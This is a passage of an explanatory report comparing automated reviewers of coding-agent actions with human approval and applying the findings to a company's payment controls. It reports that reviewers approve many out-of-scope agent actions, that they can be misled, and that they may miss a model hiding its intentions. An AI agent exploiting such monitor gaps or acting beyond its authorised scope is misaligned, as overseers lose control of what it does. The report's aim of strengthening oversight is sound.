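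OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area and needed no approval. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven, and the agent had to stop and ask a person in three cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overreaching actions, but testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it offers no guarantees and isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions.

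### What happens when the rules are unstated

An independent test in November found much higher miss rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code ordinary technical tasks with vague limits. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own.

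| Automated reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | The same actions, after the user stated the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 8% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 20–26% |

In 132 of the 143 cases, the limit wasn't in the user's request or in anything the agent had looked up, so a careful person with the same information might have approved many of them too. Adding one sentence that stated the limits greatly reduced the misses, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. More powerful models didn't reliably help. With a stronger model, Codex's reviewer approved 82 of the 84 actions, compared with 77 when the usual model judged them again.

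Clear limits weren't always enough. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that they could do only limited harm. This is another reason for the purchasing department to keep its firm limits, such as approved accounts and maximum amounts, in ordinary software. An automated reviewer can check for problems that those rules don't cover.

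### Choosing between a person and an automated reviewer

The case for automated review is strongest where people approve almost everything. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. In real use, among sessions Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users of the two modes may have been doing different work.

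Reviewers can also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers of AI-written code approved 27.9% of changes in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This pattern is consistent with declining scrutiny, though the code may also have improved.

Those who want to keep human review point out that some errors leave no trace an AI can detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI review alone, and 25 did when ordinary human review was added. Even an AI that flagged every error it could detect would miss the rest, but a person reviewing unflagged cases might find them. An agent and its AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes,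 particularly when one model does both jobs, as in the tested version of Qwen Code.

Financial institutions remain accountable for the automated systems they use, according to PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026). Matt Pearce of i2c, a payments technology company, expects people to review high-stakes exceptions for another three to five years.

The department can settle the argument about catching errors by testing the clerks and the automated reviewer separately on the same seeded errors. The most useful result is the share of errors that only the clerks catch. If that share is above 8.3%, the payment gate's break-even catch rate, it is worth adding a $5 human review to the automated one.

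In Anthropic's coding test, the share was only 0.6%. At that rate, a human payment review would prevent about 34 cents in losses. Clerks who phone suppliers and compare documents may do far better. If they alone caught 20 of 100 seeded errors, the true share would probably be between 13% and 29%, and the department should keep them reviewing payments. It should calculate the result separately for changed bank accounts, because the loss is larger and a phone call can reveal fraud that no document shows.

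Accountability needs a different test, because a clerk who approves every payment provides little of it. Each quarter, an auditor could pick ten payments that skipped human review and ask the responsible manager who authorised the exemption, what the software checked and how the company would recover the money. If the manager can't answer, the department should restore the gate until the manager can, even if the automated reviewer catches more errors than the clerks.
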